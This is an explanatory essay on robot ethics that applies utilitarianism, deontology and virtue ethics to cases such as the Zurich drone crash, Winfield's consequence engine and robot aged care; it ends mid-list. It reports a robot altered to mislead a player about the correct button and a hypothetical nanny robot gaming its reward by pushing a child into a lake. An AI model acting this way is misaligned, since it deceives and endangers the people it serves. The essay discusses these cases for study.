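# Deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics in robot design

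## What do the three theories say, and what does it mean to apply them to a robot?

Robot ethics is the branch of applied ethics about how people should design, use and treat robots. Courses for engineers usually introduce it through three general theories of right and wrong. Utilitarianism is the theory that the right choice is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone affected equally. Deontology is the theory that duties and rights require some acts and forbid others, even when breaking them would produce more good. Virtue ethicists start from good character (honesty, courage, care, practical wisdom) and ask what a person who has it would do. Philosophers developed all three theories for human beings, so an engineer has to work out how to apply them to a machine.

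A drone crash in Switzerland is a good case for applying the three theories. On 9 May 2019 a delivery drone fell into a wood in Zurich, about 50 metres from a group of kindergarten children and their two teachers, but injured nobody. Matternet, a Californian company, had built the drone and was operating it for Swiss Post, the national postal company, which had flown laboratory samples between hospitals since 2017. The drone had taken blood samples from the University Hospital to a university campus that morning and was flying back empty, weighing 11.2 kilograms.

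The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Final Report No. 2390* reconstructs the drone's 73-second flight. After about 47 seconds the drone began to vibrate violently. The investigators could not establish why, though they thought a bird strike or an already damaged propeller likely. The drone had three motion sensors, but its software could use only two at a time to estimate how it was moving, so when the two estimates disagreed it could not tell which was wrong. Once the disagreement passed a set threshold, the software stopped all four motors and released a parachute. The parachute's cord snapped on a sharp edge of the frame, and the drone fell about 100 metres. A siren should have warned anyone below, but neither the children nor the teachers heard it.

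The service also did some good. According to Aviation Today (2019), it had made more than 3,000 successful deliveries by August 2019. When flights resumed in Lugano in January 2020, Swiss Post expected samples to arrive up to 45 minutes sooner than by road. Matternet's M2 drones are still used elsewhere. According to DroneXL's *Apian Drones Flew 13,000 NHS Items. One Render Shows the Blood Route* (2026), Apian has moved more than 13,000 clinical items across London by drone since October 2024, at first with another maker's aircraft. An M2 now flies the 2.1 kilometres between two hospitals in about four minutes, compared with more than half an hour by courier.

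A utilitarian would begin by asking whether the benefits to the sick outweigh the risk to people on the ground. A deontologist would ask whether a company may expose those people to the risk at all, given that they never agreed to it. A virtue ethicist would look at the engineers and ask what a conscientious one would have done about the cord, the siren and the route.

### The three theories

The theories often agree about what to do and differ only about why. In *Virtue ethics*, Hursthouse and Pettigrove (2003) give the simple example of a person in need. A utilitarian would help because helping maximises well-being, a deontologist because a moral rule such as "do as you would be done by" requires it, and a virtue ethicist because helping is charitable or benevolent. The drone is a harder case because helping some people endangers others.

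An article on ethical robots in Scientific American traces utilitarianism to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who treated ethical decisions as "moral arithmetic". Among their successors, act utilitarians apply this arithmetic to each act, as the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) explains. Rule utilitarians look for the rules that would produce the most welfare if people generally followed them, and then judge acts by those rules. The distinction matters for the drone, which crashed on an empty return leg. On its own, that flight carried risk and no benefit, so an act utilitarian can defend it only by counting the later deliveries it made possible. A rule utilitarian would compare policies, such as "fly every sample" and "fly only urgent samples, and keep clear of places where children play", over thousands of flights.

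Deontology starts from a different question, which *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) phrases as "what is my duty?" Its best-known form comes from Immanuel Kant, who stated one supreme principle in several versions. Under one version, the formula of universal law, you may act only on a principle that you could also will everyone to act on. Kant's standard example is the false promise. If everyone made false promises, nobody would believe a promise, so making a false one would no longer work. The formula also rules out an engineer's plan to certify parachutes without testing them, because if every engineer did this, certificates would be worthless.

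Under Kant's formula of humanity, you must always treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. The children in the wood were not a means to anything, since the delivery would have gone just as well without them. But the formula also protects people who are not being used. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The value of autonomy and the foundations of ethics* reads it as requiring, at the very least, that anyone affected by an action could rationally consent to it. They need not actually consent, so Matternet would not have needed a signature from every resident of Zurich. A resident who may one day need an urgent blood test could reasonably accept a small, well-managed risk from the drones. It is much harder to see how anyone could accept a parachute cord resting on a sharp edge.

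W. D. Ross, a British philosopher writing in 1930, thought Kant had made duty too rigid. He listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, repairing wrongs, helping others and not injuring them. Each holds unless another duty outweighs it in a particular case. There is no formula for ranking them, though Ross held that the duty not to injure is generally stronger than the duty to help. On this view, Matternet had real duties to both the hospital's patients and the people below, and whoever approved the route had to judge between them.

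To a virtue ethicist, a virtue is more than a record of good deeds. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hursthouse and Pettigrove describe it as a settled disposition that "goes all the way down", unlike a mere habit. It also needs practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for. Without that wisdom, courage might lead an engineer to ground the fleet at every odd reading while patients wait. The cord case also illustrates virtue ethics. Under F3322, a standard for drone parachutes available since September 2018, no sharp edge may catch or cut the lines. The investigators blamed nobody, and the example doesn't depend on blame. An engineer with the virtue of care inspects the mounting, whether or not an audit is due, because somebody will be standing underneath it.

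### Two ways to apply a theory to a robot

Applying one of these theories to a robot can mean that its designers use the theory to decide what to build, or that programmers write the theory into the software that picks the robot's actions. *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (Asaro, 2006) distinguishes these two meanings and adds a further topic, how people should treat robots, which hardly arises for a delivery drone.

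Other writers do not separate the two. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (2022) uses "deontology" for both the developers' critical attitude to their own work and the practice of setting rules for a robot's behaviour. In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) is more careful and compares the theories only as they apply to the machine's deliberation. A utilitarian program would examine the outcome of each possible action, a deontological program would check each action against a rule, and a program modelled on virtue ethics would examine the motive.

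The Zurich drone did none of this. Its software had an instruction to stop the motors and release the parachute if the estimates disagreed by more than a set amount. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) calls such machines implicit ethical agents, meaning that their makers have built safety into the design, as with a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent would have general principles and work out what to do when they conflict. In 2009, Moor thought sophisticated explicit agents were still some way off.

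An instruction and the reasons for it can fit different theories. The drone's instruction looks deontological because it requires one act under one condition, with no weighing of outcomes. Yet a team could adopt it on purely utilitarian grounds, expecting fewer injuries over thousands of flights if every unstable drone comes down by parachute. Conversely, engineers who believe they have a duty to protect bystanders might give the drone a camera and a utilitarian program that picks the landing spot with the lowest expected harm. The difference is greater for virtue ethics. Moor speaks of a "built-in virtue" in safe machines, but a parachute release has no character or motives, so any honesty or courage must belong to people.

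People make some of the most important choices outside the software, including whether to fly, over which wood, and with how many cords. No one made a moral decision during the flight. A human flight director was monitoring it and could order the drone to land, hover or turn back. But the data on the director's screen did not show the vibrations, and once the emergency system tripped, the director could no longer control the drone. Long before take-off, the people who set the threshold, attached the cord and picked the siren had made the decisions that mattered. Asaro concludes more generally that designers choose whatever ethical scheme a robot has, and that even when a robot learns its rules, the designer of the learning method is responsible for how well it works.

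### Why a robot's design is not morally neutral

*Materializing Morality* (Verbeek, 2006) claims that engineering design is "an inherently moral activity" even when everything works. An engineer might reply that a drone is only a tool, and that the morality lies in what people do with it. The crash is awkward for the engineer's view, since everyone was using the drone as intended. But it doesn't establish Verbeek's broader claim, because a badly mounted cord shows only that engineers can make mistakes.

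Ethics is about how to act, and the things people use help shape how they act, so the people who design those things help answer an ethical question. A speed bump slows drivers down because it can damage their shock absorbers, whatever they think of the speed limit. Such effects can also be unintended. Revolving doors, which are meant to keep out draughts, turned out to exclude wheelchair users. A medical drone may have unintended effects too, because a hospital four minutes by air from a large laboratory has less reason to keep its own.

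Verbeek admits that designers cannot foresee all of this. The telephone, for example, began as an aid for people who were hard of hearing. Some critics objected that engineers should not steer other people's behaviour. Verbeek answers that they do so anyway, and that if nobody discusses this openly, the designers decide it alone. He prefers to bring the people concerned into the design process while the design can still change.

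### Who is affected, and what counts as usable guidance

A direct stakeholder is a person who uses or works with the robot, such as the laboratory worker who unloads the samples or the flight director. An indirect stakeholder is a person affected by the robot who neither uses it nor chose it. Examples include the children in the wood, the patients whose blood the drone carried, and a van driver who loses the courier work. Indirect stakeholders can gain from a robot as well as suffer from it, but they are seldom on the design team, which consists of the people who decide what the robot is for, what it measures and how it behaves, and those they consult. Value sensitive design, a method for identifying stakeholders and their values early, is one attempt to correct this.

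Knowing who is affected does not yet tell an engineer what to do. "Respect the people below" is good advice, but nobody can build it. Guidance becomes usable when an engineer can turn it into one of the following, most of which the aftermath of the crash illustrates:

- A requirement, which fixes what the robot must have. Matternet removed the sharp edges and fitted two parachute cords in place of one.
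- A limit on some quantity. Matternet cut the drone's top speed over the ground from 20 to 16 metres per second.
- A weight, which fixes how much one consideration counts against another. Many robots choose their movements with a cost function, a formula that scores the options so that the software can take the one with the lowest score. A route planner could, say, charge ten times as much for a minute above a playground as for a minute above a river.
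- A test that the robot can fail. The investigators recommended that people on the ground should be able to hear the siren, and Matternet installed a 100-decibel one.
- A decision not to build, or not to fly. Swiss Post grounded the drones from May 2019 until January 2020. It gave up the service for good at the end of 2022, but for a different reason: under the regulations in force, Swiss Post explained, it could not use the drones widely enough or make a profit.

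Some design choices, such as filing down a sharp edge, don't require an ethical theory. A theory is useful for questions that the engineering leaves open, and the investigators found at least two. One was whether the safety of strangers justifies building a drone with six rotors instead of four. A drone with four cannot stay up if any one of them fails, which the investigators estimated, in a simplified calculation, would happen once in 400 flight hours. With six rotors, it takes two failures to bring the drone down, and the estimate becomes once in about 85,000 hours.

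The other question was how hard a drone may hit a person. Had the parachute held, the empty 11.2 kg drone would have landed at about 4.6 metres per second, with a kinetic energy (½mv²) of roughly 118 joules. Many authorities treat 80 joules as the threshold for a fatal injury, a figure that goes back to military research from around the First World War. No regulation set a limit when the drone crashed. In January 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration published one for unrestricted flight over people, under which a drone must not be able to injure anyone worse than a rigid object striking with about 15 joules would. Engineers can design to such a limit, but they cannot determine by measurement alone how much danger to a child in a wood is acceptable so that someone else's blood test arrives sooner.

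## What does utilitarianism give a robot engineer?

Of the three theories, utilitarianism comes closest to something engineers already do. A robot can rarely be certain what will follow from an action, so a utilitarian engineer would have its software rank actions by expected utility. This is the average value of the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

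Here *a* is an action and the sum runs over its possible outcomes *o*. P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the robot takes the action, and U(o) is a number for how good the outcome is. The software picks the action with the highest total. A cost function works the same way with the sign reversed, so an engineer who has tuned a route planner already has most of the tools needed.

The formula is utilitarian only when U stands for the total welfare of everyone affected. By itself it is not a moral theory, since a burglar could use it to choose which house to rob. Most cost functions measure something much narrower than welfare, such as travel time, energy and distance from obstacles.

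If the sensors of a drone like the one in Zurich begin to disagree above a wood, the drone can release its parachute at once or fly on for a few seconds to an empty field. An engineer might score a harmless landing 0, a damaged drone −1 and an injured person −1,000. (All the numbers here are invented.) Releasing the parachute now has a 0.2% chance of injuring someone under the trees, and otherwise damages only the drone. Flying on has a 99% chance of a harmless landing, a 0.9% chance of a crash that hurts no one and a 0.1% chance of injuring someone.

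- Release now: 0.002 × (−1,000) + 0.998 × (−1) = −2.998
- Fly on: 0.001 × (−1,000) + 0.009 × (−1) + 0.99 × 0 = −1.009

So the drone should fly on. But if the 1% risk of a crash includes a 0.4% chance of injuring someone, flying on scores −4.006 and the drone should release the parachute. The answer changes when the chance of injury is about 0.3%. It also depends on the scores. If the chance stays at 0.4% but an injury counts as −100, flying on is again the better choice, scoring −0.406 against −1.198 for the parachute. Utilitarianism gives the engineer a clear way to calculate, but somebody still has to find the probabilities and decide how much worse an injury is than a broken drone.

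### Winfield's consequence engine

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, led one of the first attempts to make a physical robot choose actions by their predicted effects on others. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes the mechanism, a simulator called a consequence engine that runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. For each action the robot could take next, the engine predicts the outcome for the robot and anyone nearby, and scores the danger to each. A separate layer of rules then uses the scores to steer the controller's choice.

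The paper illustrates this with a human walking towards a hole while a robot stands nearby. The danger scale runs from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and a low-speed collision scores 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
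| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |

A robot that protected only itself would turn left or stand still. Under Winfield's rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the human, which here means turning right and bumping into her.

Winfield's rule does not add the two danger columns, although adding them would give the same answer here, since turning right totals 8 and the alternatives total 10 or 20. If a collision scored 6 for each party, turning right would total 12. A robot that added the columns would then let the human fall, but one that followed Winfield's rule would still attempt the rescue. A utilitarian can accept this, because a robot of this kind has no welfare, and damage to it matters only through its effects on people.

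The team ran the experiments with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. A second e-puck stood in for the human. The hole, 60 centimetres square, existed only in software. The rescuer received its position, but the other robot could not detect it and drove straight at it. The engine started afresh every half second, and in that time the simulator could cover about 300 seconds of movement. The team used this capacity to simulate about 30 possible actions for ten seconds each. The simulator modelled the other robot as continuing in a straight line at the same speed.

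On its own, the rescuer avoided the hole every time. With one robot to protect, it left its route and drove into the other's path, which triggered that robot's collision avoidance and turned it away from the hole. This also worked on every run. The protected robot was an e-puck, and a person might not swerve as neatly.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) recalls that the team wanted something more than "we built it and it works just fine". So they added a second robot to save, which started at the same distance from the hole as the first. Over 33 runs, the rescuer saved one robot 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

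In those 14 runs, the rescuer had time to save one robot. Winfield saw on the videos that it would start towards one, detect the danger to the other, turn, and arrive too late for either. The engine kept no memory of its last choice, so nothing made the rescuer stick to it. The successes were largely due to noise. When one robot happened to set off slightly earlier, the engine detected its danger first and the rescuer started moving.

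This failure doesn't count against utilitarianism, since saving either robot is better than saving neither, even when the two are tied. The robot would have done better to toss a coin and stick to the result. The team deliberately added no such rule because they thought ethics, not engineering, should determine whom to save. That concern is reasonable, but it is a weak reason to let a robot keep changing course until it is too late to save either.

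Winfield started with consequences for a practical reason. They "can be estimated" (*How ethical is your ethical robot?*, Robohub, 2015), whereas it is much harder to work out how to build a robot with duties or virtues. A simulator uses positions and speeds to predict later ones, which an engineer can score for danger, but it produces nothing that corresponds to a motive or a character.

The contrast is less sharp for duties, because a programmer can write some of them as prohibitions. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) credit Ronald Arkin and colleagues with the first implemented system of machine ethics, software for autonomous weapons that vetoed any action that broke a listed prohibition. Arkin's system predates Winfield's work by several years.

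Winfield also asked a philosopher, Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whether the robot was ethical at all. She said it was, in a limited sense. Her reason was that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so the robot could take account of one kind of moral consideration. That did not mean it could choose the right action all things considered.

### What later versions changed

Thirty-three runs can't show what will happen on the next one, so Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine for checking with a model checker, a program that works through every possible run of another program. To keep the number of runs finite, they replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid that had a hole in the middle and two simulated humans who might each step towards the hole.

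Dennis and colleagues used the checker to prove that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that no human ever fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human. They did prove that whenever the robot detected that a human was in danger and had a safe path to that human, the human did not fall in. An engineer can use this property as a test, since it only requires the robot to save people it can reach.

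The rebuilt engine also added up harm across people. It first kept the actions with the lowest total harm to humans, and considered harm to robots only to choose among those. With the original scores, bumping three people (12) would count as worse than letting one person fall into the hole (10), which suggests that engineers should not reuse such scores from a demonstration in a product.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the idea to NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, with the explicit aim of implementing consequentialist ethics, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. The software combined the predicted results of each action into one desirability score. To prevent needless switching, it imposed the best action only if that action scored at least 0.2 higher than the next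 best. The robot also obeyed spoken orders unless this would let the other robot come to harm. None of the four experiments had more than one robot to protect, so they did not repeat the dilemma. The 0.2 margin alone would not settle an exact tie.

The next experiment showed that small code changes can make the same software selfish or harmful. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) set up a guessing game in which one NAO robot, standing in for a human player, had to pick the correct one of two buttons. A second NAO knew the answer. When its software scored actions by the result for the player, it pointed out the correct button whenever the player headed for the wrong one. They then changed a single line of code so that the software counted only the robot's own result, and the robot took the correct button for itself. When they put a minus sign in front of the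 player's score, the robot directed the player to the wrong button.

"The Dark Side of Ethical Robots" concludes that the risk of tampering by manufacturers, users or hackers raises serious doubts about putting ethical decisions into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. The paper acknowledges that a hacker can misuse an ordinary car too, but argues that an explicitly ethical robot is easier to attack because a few rules control its behaviour.

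Other members of the group came to doubt the score for a different reason. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, including Winfield, argue that it is often hard to extract an explanation from a utility function. An accident investigator who asks why a drone flew on will learn little from hearing that −1.009 is greater than −2.998. The team therefore kept the simulator but replaced the single score with explicit logical rules, and logged each step so that people could inspect it afterwards. Engineers who reject utilitarianism can likewise use a simulator to predict consequences without adding them up.

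### Do people want robots to sacrifice one for many?

Deciding whether to kill one person to save several is harder than choosing between two rescues. An act utilitarian would make the sacrifice if nothing else were at stake. In 2015 the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues ran two online experiments, with a total of 316 participants, to test whether people expect the same of robots. Participants expected a robot to sacrifice one person for the good of many more strongly than they expected a human to, and they blamed a robot more than a human for failing to do so. They generally thought the sacrifice was permissible for a human, but they blamed a human more for making it than for doing nothing.

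In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found further evidence of this asymmetry in three studies where an agent could sacrifice one person to save four. Participants blamed robots more for inaction and humans more for action. In *AI in the Sky*, which uses the case of a military strike, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) suggest that people are slower to see an artificial agent as part of a social structure, and so justify its actions differently.

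Malle's results do not show that the public wants utilitarian robots. The eight experiments in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, with 3,752 participants, removed the option of doing nothing. In the early ones, participants thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim of an accident than of a robot that rescued the two people who had caused it, even though rescuing the two would save more lives. In nine studies, Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* found that people would rather machines did not make moral decisions at all, whether in driving, law, medicine or war. Both results are compatible with Malle's, since someone can object to a robot making the choice and still have views about what it should choose.

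These experiments measure whom people blame in imagined cases, not what is right. A utilitarian engineer should still care about them, because people who distrust a robot may refuse to use it and lose whatever good it would have done.

### Forecasts, probabilities and sensors

Most robots will never face such a dilemma. The everyday difficulty is choosing what to put into the formula, starting with how far ahead to predict. Winfield's engine predicted ten seconds ahead, during which the robots in danger could travel about 70 centimetres. Predicting twice as far ahead would have halved the number of actions it could test. Ten seconds is long enough to predict a fall into a hole in the floor, but too short to predict a harm that builds up over months, such as a patient growing weaker because a robot fetches everything. Longer forecasts are also harder to interpret because, as *Implementations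 in Machine Ethics* points out, some outcomes would have happened whatever the machine did.

Winfield's engine forecast one outcome for each action and assigned it no probability, in effect treating it as certain. It relied on a new forecast half a second later to correct any error. This works when a robot approaches a hole slowly and can still change course, but a drone that has deployed its parachute cannot reverse that decision.

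For rare failures, engineers may have little evidence for estimating the probability, as the Zurich investigators found. They can still work out the probability at which their decision would change, which in the drone example was a 0.3% chance of injury. If nobody can tell whether the true chance is above or below 0.3%, the formula does not settle the decision, and the team would do better to look for an option that is acceptable either way, such as a route that avoids the wood.

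Utility is the hardest part, because no sensor records welfare. In Vanderelst and Winfield's 2017 experiments, the "human" counted as safer the farther it ended up from a dangerous spot. The score was 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))), where d is the distance in metres. This gives 0.5 at 25 centimetres and about 0.92 at 50. The robot put protection first whenever the score was 0.75 or lower, which means a distance of about 36 centimetres or less. Vanderelst and Winfield say that they chose the shape of the curve arbitrarily and that other values gave similar results. That is fine for a laboratory demonstration, but many things that matter to people at home can't be measured as distances.

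Dennis and Fisher call well-being in general "not a concept easily captured in a function". A simulation can predict a collision, but it cannot show whether a robot is eroding someone's freedom to run their own life. In their example of a home robot whose owner smokes, software that scored only health would favour hiding the cigarettes. They suggest that the robot should check that the owner knows the risks and then not interfere. Even for health, the answer can depend on the measure used, according to the survey. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year of life for less if the person is ill.

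A poorly chosen proxy for welfare can even reward harm. In *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022) imagine a robot nanny whose software assigns 0.5 to a child having been rescued, −0.2 to a child being in the water, and 0 to leaving a dry child alone. A robot that predicts that a rescue is very likely to succeed would therefore push the child into the lake and pull the child out, for a net gain of 0.3.

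Yun and colleagues conclude that software should score whole sequences of events and take account of who caused them. Two of the methods they try rank repeated pushing and rescuing below a single rescue, but none has every property they want. A utilitarian has a simpler diagnosis, which is that the numbers never measured the child's welfare. A child who is pushed into the lake and rescued is no better off than one who stayed dry, so a correct utility function would give the robot no reason to push. The designers of the imaginary nanny made an easy mistake, though, because a rescue is much easier to detect than whether a child is having a good afternoon.

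### Happiness in a robot-run nursing home

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Robots in aged care* (2015) that a team that could measure happiness perfectly might still build something terrible. He describes a windowless nursing home with no human staff. Beds lift the residents, a machine "like a cross between an octopus and a car wash" bathes them, and robot companions keep them chatting and laughing. Relatives visit by video robot, and nobody from outside has entered the building for five years. The residents seem happy, perhaps happier than they would be with overworked and sometimes rude human carers, so they would presumably report high satisfaction in a survey.

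Sparrow thinks that this home would be a dystopia because happiness is only part of a good life. Nobody would call it good care to strap people to their beds and keep them blissful on morphine. Giving people what they want is not enough either, because they may want trivial things, and they tend to lower their hopes to fit their circumstances. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. Sparrow therefore favours an objective-list account of welfare, on which certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Such lists typically include health, friendship and freedom from pain.

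Two more entries, recognition and respect, explain what is wrong with the home. Recognition means having relationships with others who acknowledge you as a particular person and a valued member of a community. Respect means that others give your aims the same weight as anyone else's. Sparrow argues that only people can provide either, because machines have no inner life and do not share human vulnerability. A robot might convince a resident that it recognises her, but she would be mistaken about her own situation.

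A utilitarian can agree with nearly all of this, because utilitarianism leaves open what welfare is. If welfare includes recognition and respect, then a home without them has less welfare in it, however cheerful the residents are, and a utilitarian can condemn it for the same reason Sparrow does. The argument refutes a design team's assumption that happiness is the whole of welfare, but it does not refute utilitarianism. Even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis can include some of what such a home lacks. Green, in *Social Robots, AI, and Ethics*, counts the isolation of elderly people from human contact among the costs of robots.

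This reply makes the engineer's job harder because a robot can count smiles with a camera but has no way to detect recognition. The team therefore needs a substitute it can check, such as a requirement that residents' weekly hours with other people must not fall after the robot arrives. This requirement would also address Sparrow's economic worry. Many roboticists say their machines will assist human carers, but Sparrow calls this expectation naive because the sector is under constant pressure to cut costs, and a robot that does a carer's task more cheaply will probably replace the carer.

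A list also doesn't settle how much of one good is worth giving up for another. Sparrow accepts that some people would rather have a robot than a stranger bathe or dress them, and that choosing how to live probably belongs on the list. A bathing robot could well be an improvement for someone who finds a stranger's help humiliating. Sparrow gives the choice of a robot less weight when the only alternative is neglect.

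The deepest disagreement is about whether something can be bad for a person who never experiences it as bad. Sparrow thinks it can, and that even someone with severe dementia has a better life with human relationships, whether or not they are aware of them. A utilitarian who identifies welfare with happiness must deny this. Engineers can design a care robot without resolving the question, because the two views rarely lead to different designs. Sparrow himself thinks it very unlikely that people would flourish with only robots to care for them, so a team that cares only about happiness still has good reason to protect human contact. The team must still decide which outcomes to count and how much weight to give each, and Sparrow notes that engineers, officials and companies usually make these choices, rather than the isolated older people affected by them.

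## How can adding up happiness silence people outside the design team?

Utilitarians rank options by aggregation, which combines different people's gains and losses into one score. A design team that does this can silence people who had no part in the design. The team may leave them out of the sum, or it may count them correctly and still build the robot because other people's gains outweigh their losses.

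Suppose a delivery robot drives on the pavement and often stops on the ramps between the pavement and the road. Real pavement robots have blocked wheelchair users, but the numbers here are imaginary. A thousand customers gain 1 unit of welfare each because they no longer have to go out for milk. Five wheelchair users each lose much more than that because they can't cross the road without the ramps.

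| Loss to each wheelchair user | Total for customers | Total for wheelchair users | Full sum | Sum over customers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | +1,000 | −1,250 | −250 | +1,000 |
| 60 | +1,000 | −300 | +700 | +1,000 |

If each wheelchair user loses 250 units, the robot does more harm than good. A team that counts only its customers will build it anyway, because it calculates a gain of 1,000. This misuses utilitarianism, which counts everyone affected, and a utilitarian would object to it as strongly as anyone.

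At 60 units each, the full sum comes out in favour of building the robot. The arithmetic is correct and includes everyone, yet five people bear the whole loss so that a thousand others can each gain a little. The objection here is to utilitarianism itself, because building the robot is the right choice under that theory.

A utilitarian should still check whether the team has compared enough options. Suppose a second version of the robot never stops on a ramp. It is slightly slower, so each customer gains 0.9 units, but each wheelchair user loses only 2. The full sum is 900 − 10 = +890, which beats the first version's +700. A team that counted only customers would reject the second version because 900 is less than 1,000, even though it does less harm to wheelchair users.

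### Whom to count, what to measure and how to combine it

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) examines machines that would follow the combined ethical views of society. This approach appeals to engineers who would rather not choose an ethical theory themselves. Baum argues that they still have to choose, because society has no single combined view. Before the machine can start learning from anyone, its designers have to make three decisions: standing (who counts), measurement (how to find out what each of them values) and aggregation (how to combine the results). What the machine does depends on these decisions.

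Baum is concerned with combining people's ethical views, whereas a utilitarian adds up welfare. But Baum points out that a utilitarian also has to decide whom to count, and the other two decisions apply as well.

The customers-only team goes wrong on standing. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants. They may like to travel fast, while almost everyone else would benefit if the car saved energy. One study he cites found that the energy efficiency of such cars varied by 13% depending on their programming. If the car learns only from its occupants, the team has given no standing to anyone outside the car. The team can do this without deciding to exclude them, by taking its data from the people who are easiest to reach.

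People disagree about who counts as "everyone affected." Baum asks about children, future generations and animals, and notes that robots already manage livestock on some farms. If those robots learn their values only from people, they could continue the mistreatment of animals or make it worse. Utilitarians disagree about some of these cases, but they all agree that wheelchair users count, so a team can't use the disputed cases to excuse leaving wheelchair users out.

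People can also have standing and still go largely unheard because of how the team measures their losses. Suppose each of the five people really loses 250 units, but the team asks a few colleagues who walk to work, and they guess 60. The team now counts all five people but still gets +700 instead of −250. Better data might not help. If the robot logs each time it blocks someone's way, it will record fewer incidents once wheelchair users start avoiding that street, so a worse robot may appear to have a better record.

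Different methods of learning what people value can give opposite answers even for one person. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car programmed to infer her values from her driving would favor speed, but one programmed to use her answers about how she ought to drive would favor saving energy. He thinks either result could be considered her true view. Learning from feedback also gives more weight to people who send it often. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever wrote to it, and a small group taught it to be obscene by messaging it repeatedly. A delivery company that tunes its robot using ratings in its app would likewise hear most from heavy users.

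The wheelchair users who lose 60 units each are outweighed at the aggregation stage. Baum warns that a rule of one vote each can lead to a "tyranny of the majority". In the pavement example, a vote would be worse for the minority than a sum. If everyone voted for their own interest, the robot would win by 1,000 to 5 even if the five lost 250 units each. A full utilitarian sum would stop the robot in that case, because it counts how much each person has at stake.

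To use that information, a team must be able to compare the strength of different people's concerns. Baum notes that many people hold protected values, which they refuse to trade for anything. A wheelchair user may consider access to the street a right and so refuse to say how many grocery deliveries it is worth. The team can treat her concern as infinitely strong, but it will then conflict with someone else's infinite concern. If the team assigns a finite number instead, it misrepresents what she believes.

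### Are five losses and a thousand gains the same kind of thing?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls complained that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". It makes sense to put up with a painful hour at the dentist for healthy teeth, because the person who suffers also benefits. Rawls thought that utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society, as if it were one person. Robert Nozick made a similar argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Society consists of separate people with one life each, so no larger being enjoys the +700, and five of those people have lost 60 units and got nothing back.

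The objection has force here, but it can't mean that no one may ever lose out. A new hospital brings noise and traffic to the people next door, yet few would conclude that nobody should build hospitals. The thousand customers are separate people too, and each has a small claim. But the objection does show that a positive total doesn't explain to the five why they should lose out for the benefit of others. The company could give them a better answer by compensating them out of its profits. A positive total suggests there may be enough to compensate them, but the total is positive whether or not the company does so.

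One utilitarian reply relies on diminishing marginal utility, the idea that the more someone has of a good, the less a little extra adds to their welfare. This usually leads utilitarians to favour people who have little, and to avoid piling large losses on a few. Suppose the team had counted only time. Each customer saves 20 minutes a week and each wheelchair user loses five hours to detours, so the robot saves customers 20,000 minutes and takes 1,500 from wheelchair users. Five hours is 15 times as long as 20 minutes, so each loss would count as 15 units. But losing five hours a week is usually far more than 15 times as bad as losing 20 minutes, since it may mean giving up a job or seeing friends less often. Diminishing marginal utility is therefore a reason to put each loss at 60 or 250 units.

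Diminishing returns are a good reason not to add up minutes, but they don't answer Rawls's objection, because the team has already allowed for them in converting minutes into welfare. The full sum is still +700 when the losses are 60 units each.

Another reply is prioritarianism, the view that a unit of welfare matters more morally when it goes to someone who has less of it. Suppose each customer rises from 100 units of welfare to 101, while each wheelchair user falls from 80 to 20. A team could give priority to the worse off by adding up the square roots of these levels.

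- Customers: 1,000 × (√101 − √100) ≈ +49.9
- Wheelchair users: 5 × (√20 − √80) ≈ −22.4

The total still favors building the robot, but by a smaller margin. Under a steeper scale, which scores a welfare level *w* as −1/*w*, the customers gain about 0.099 in total and the wheelchair users lose about 0.188, so the team should not build it. But the company can reverse that result by finding more customers. Outweighing the five wheelchair users' losses takes 301 customers with a plain sum, 449 with square roots and 1,894 with the steeper scale. Extra weight for the worse off makes a minority's serious losses harder to outweigh, but enough small gains will always outweigh them as long as the weights are finite and the scores are added across people.

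### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Both replies assume that a team should add up scores of some kind. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, consider it a strong candidate for the last century's most important contribution to ethical theory, and they set out its premises as follows.

- How good a risky prospect is for each person follows the rules of expected utility.
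- How good a prospect is morally follows the same rules.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally. If it is also better for someone, it is morally better. Economists call this principle ex-ante Pareto.

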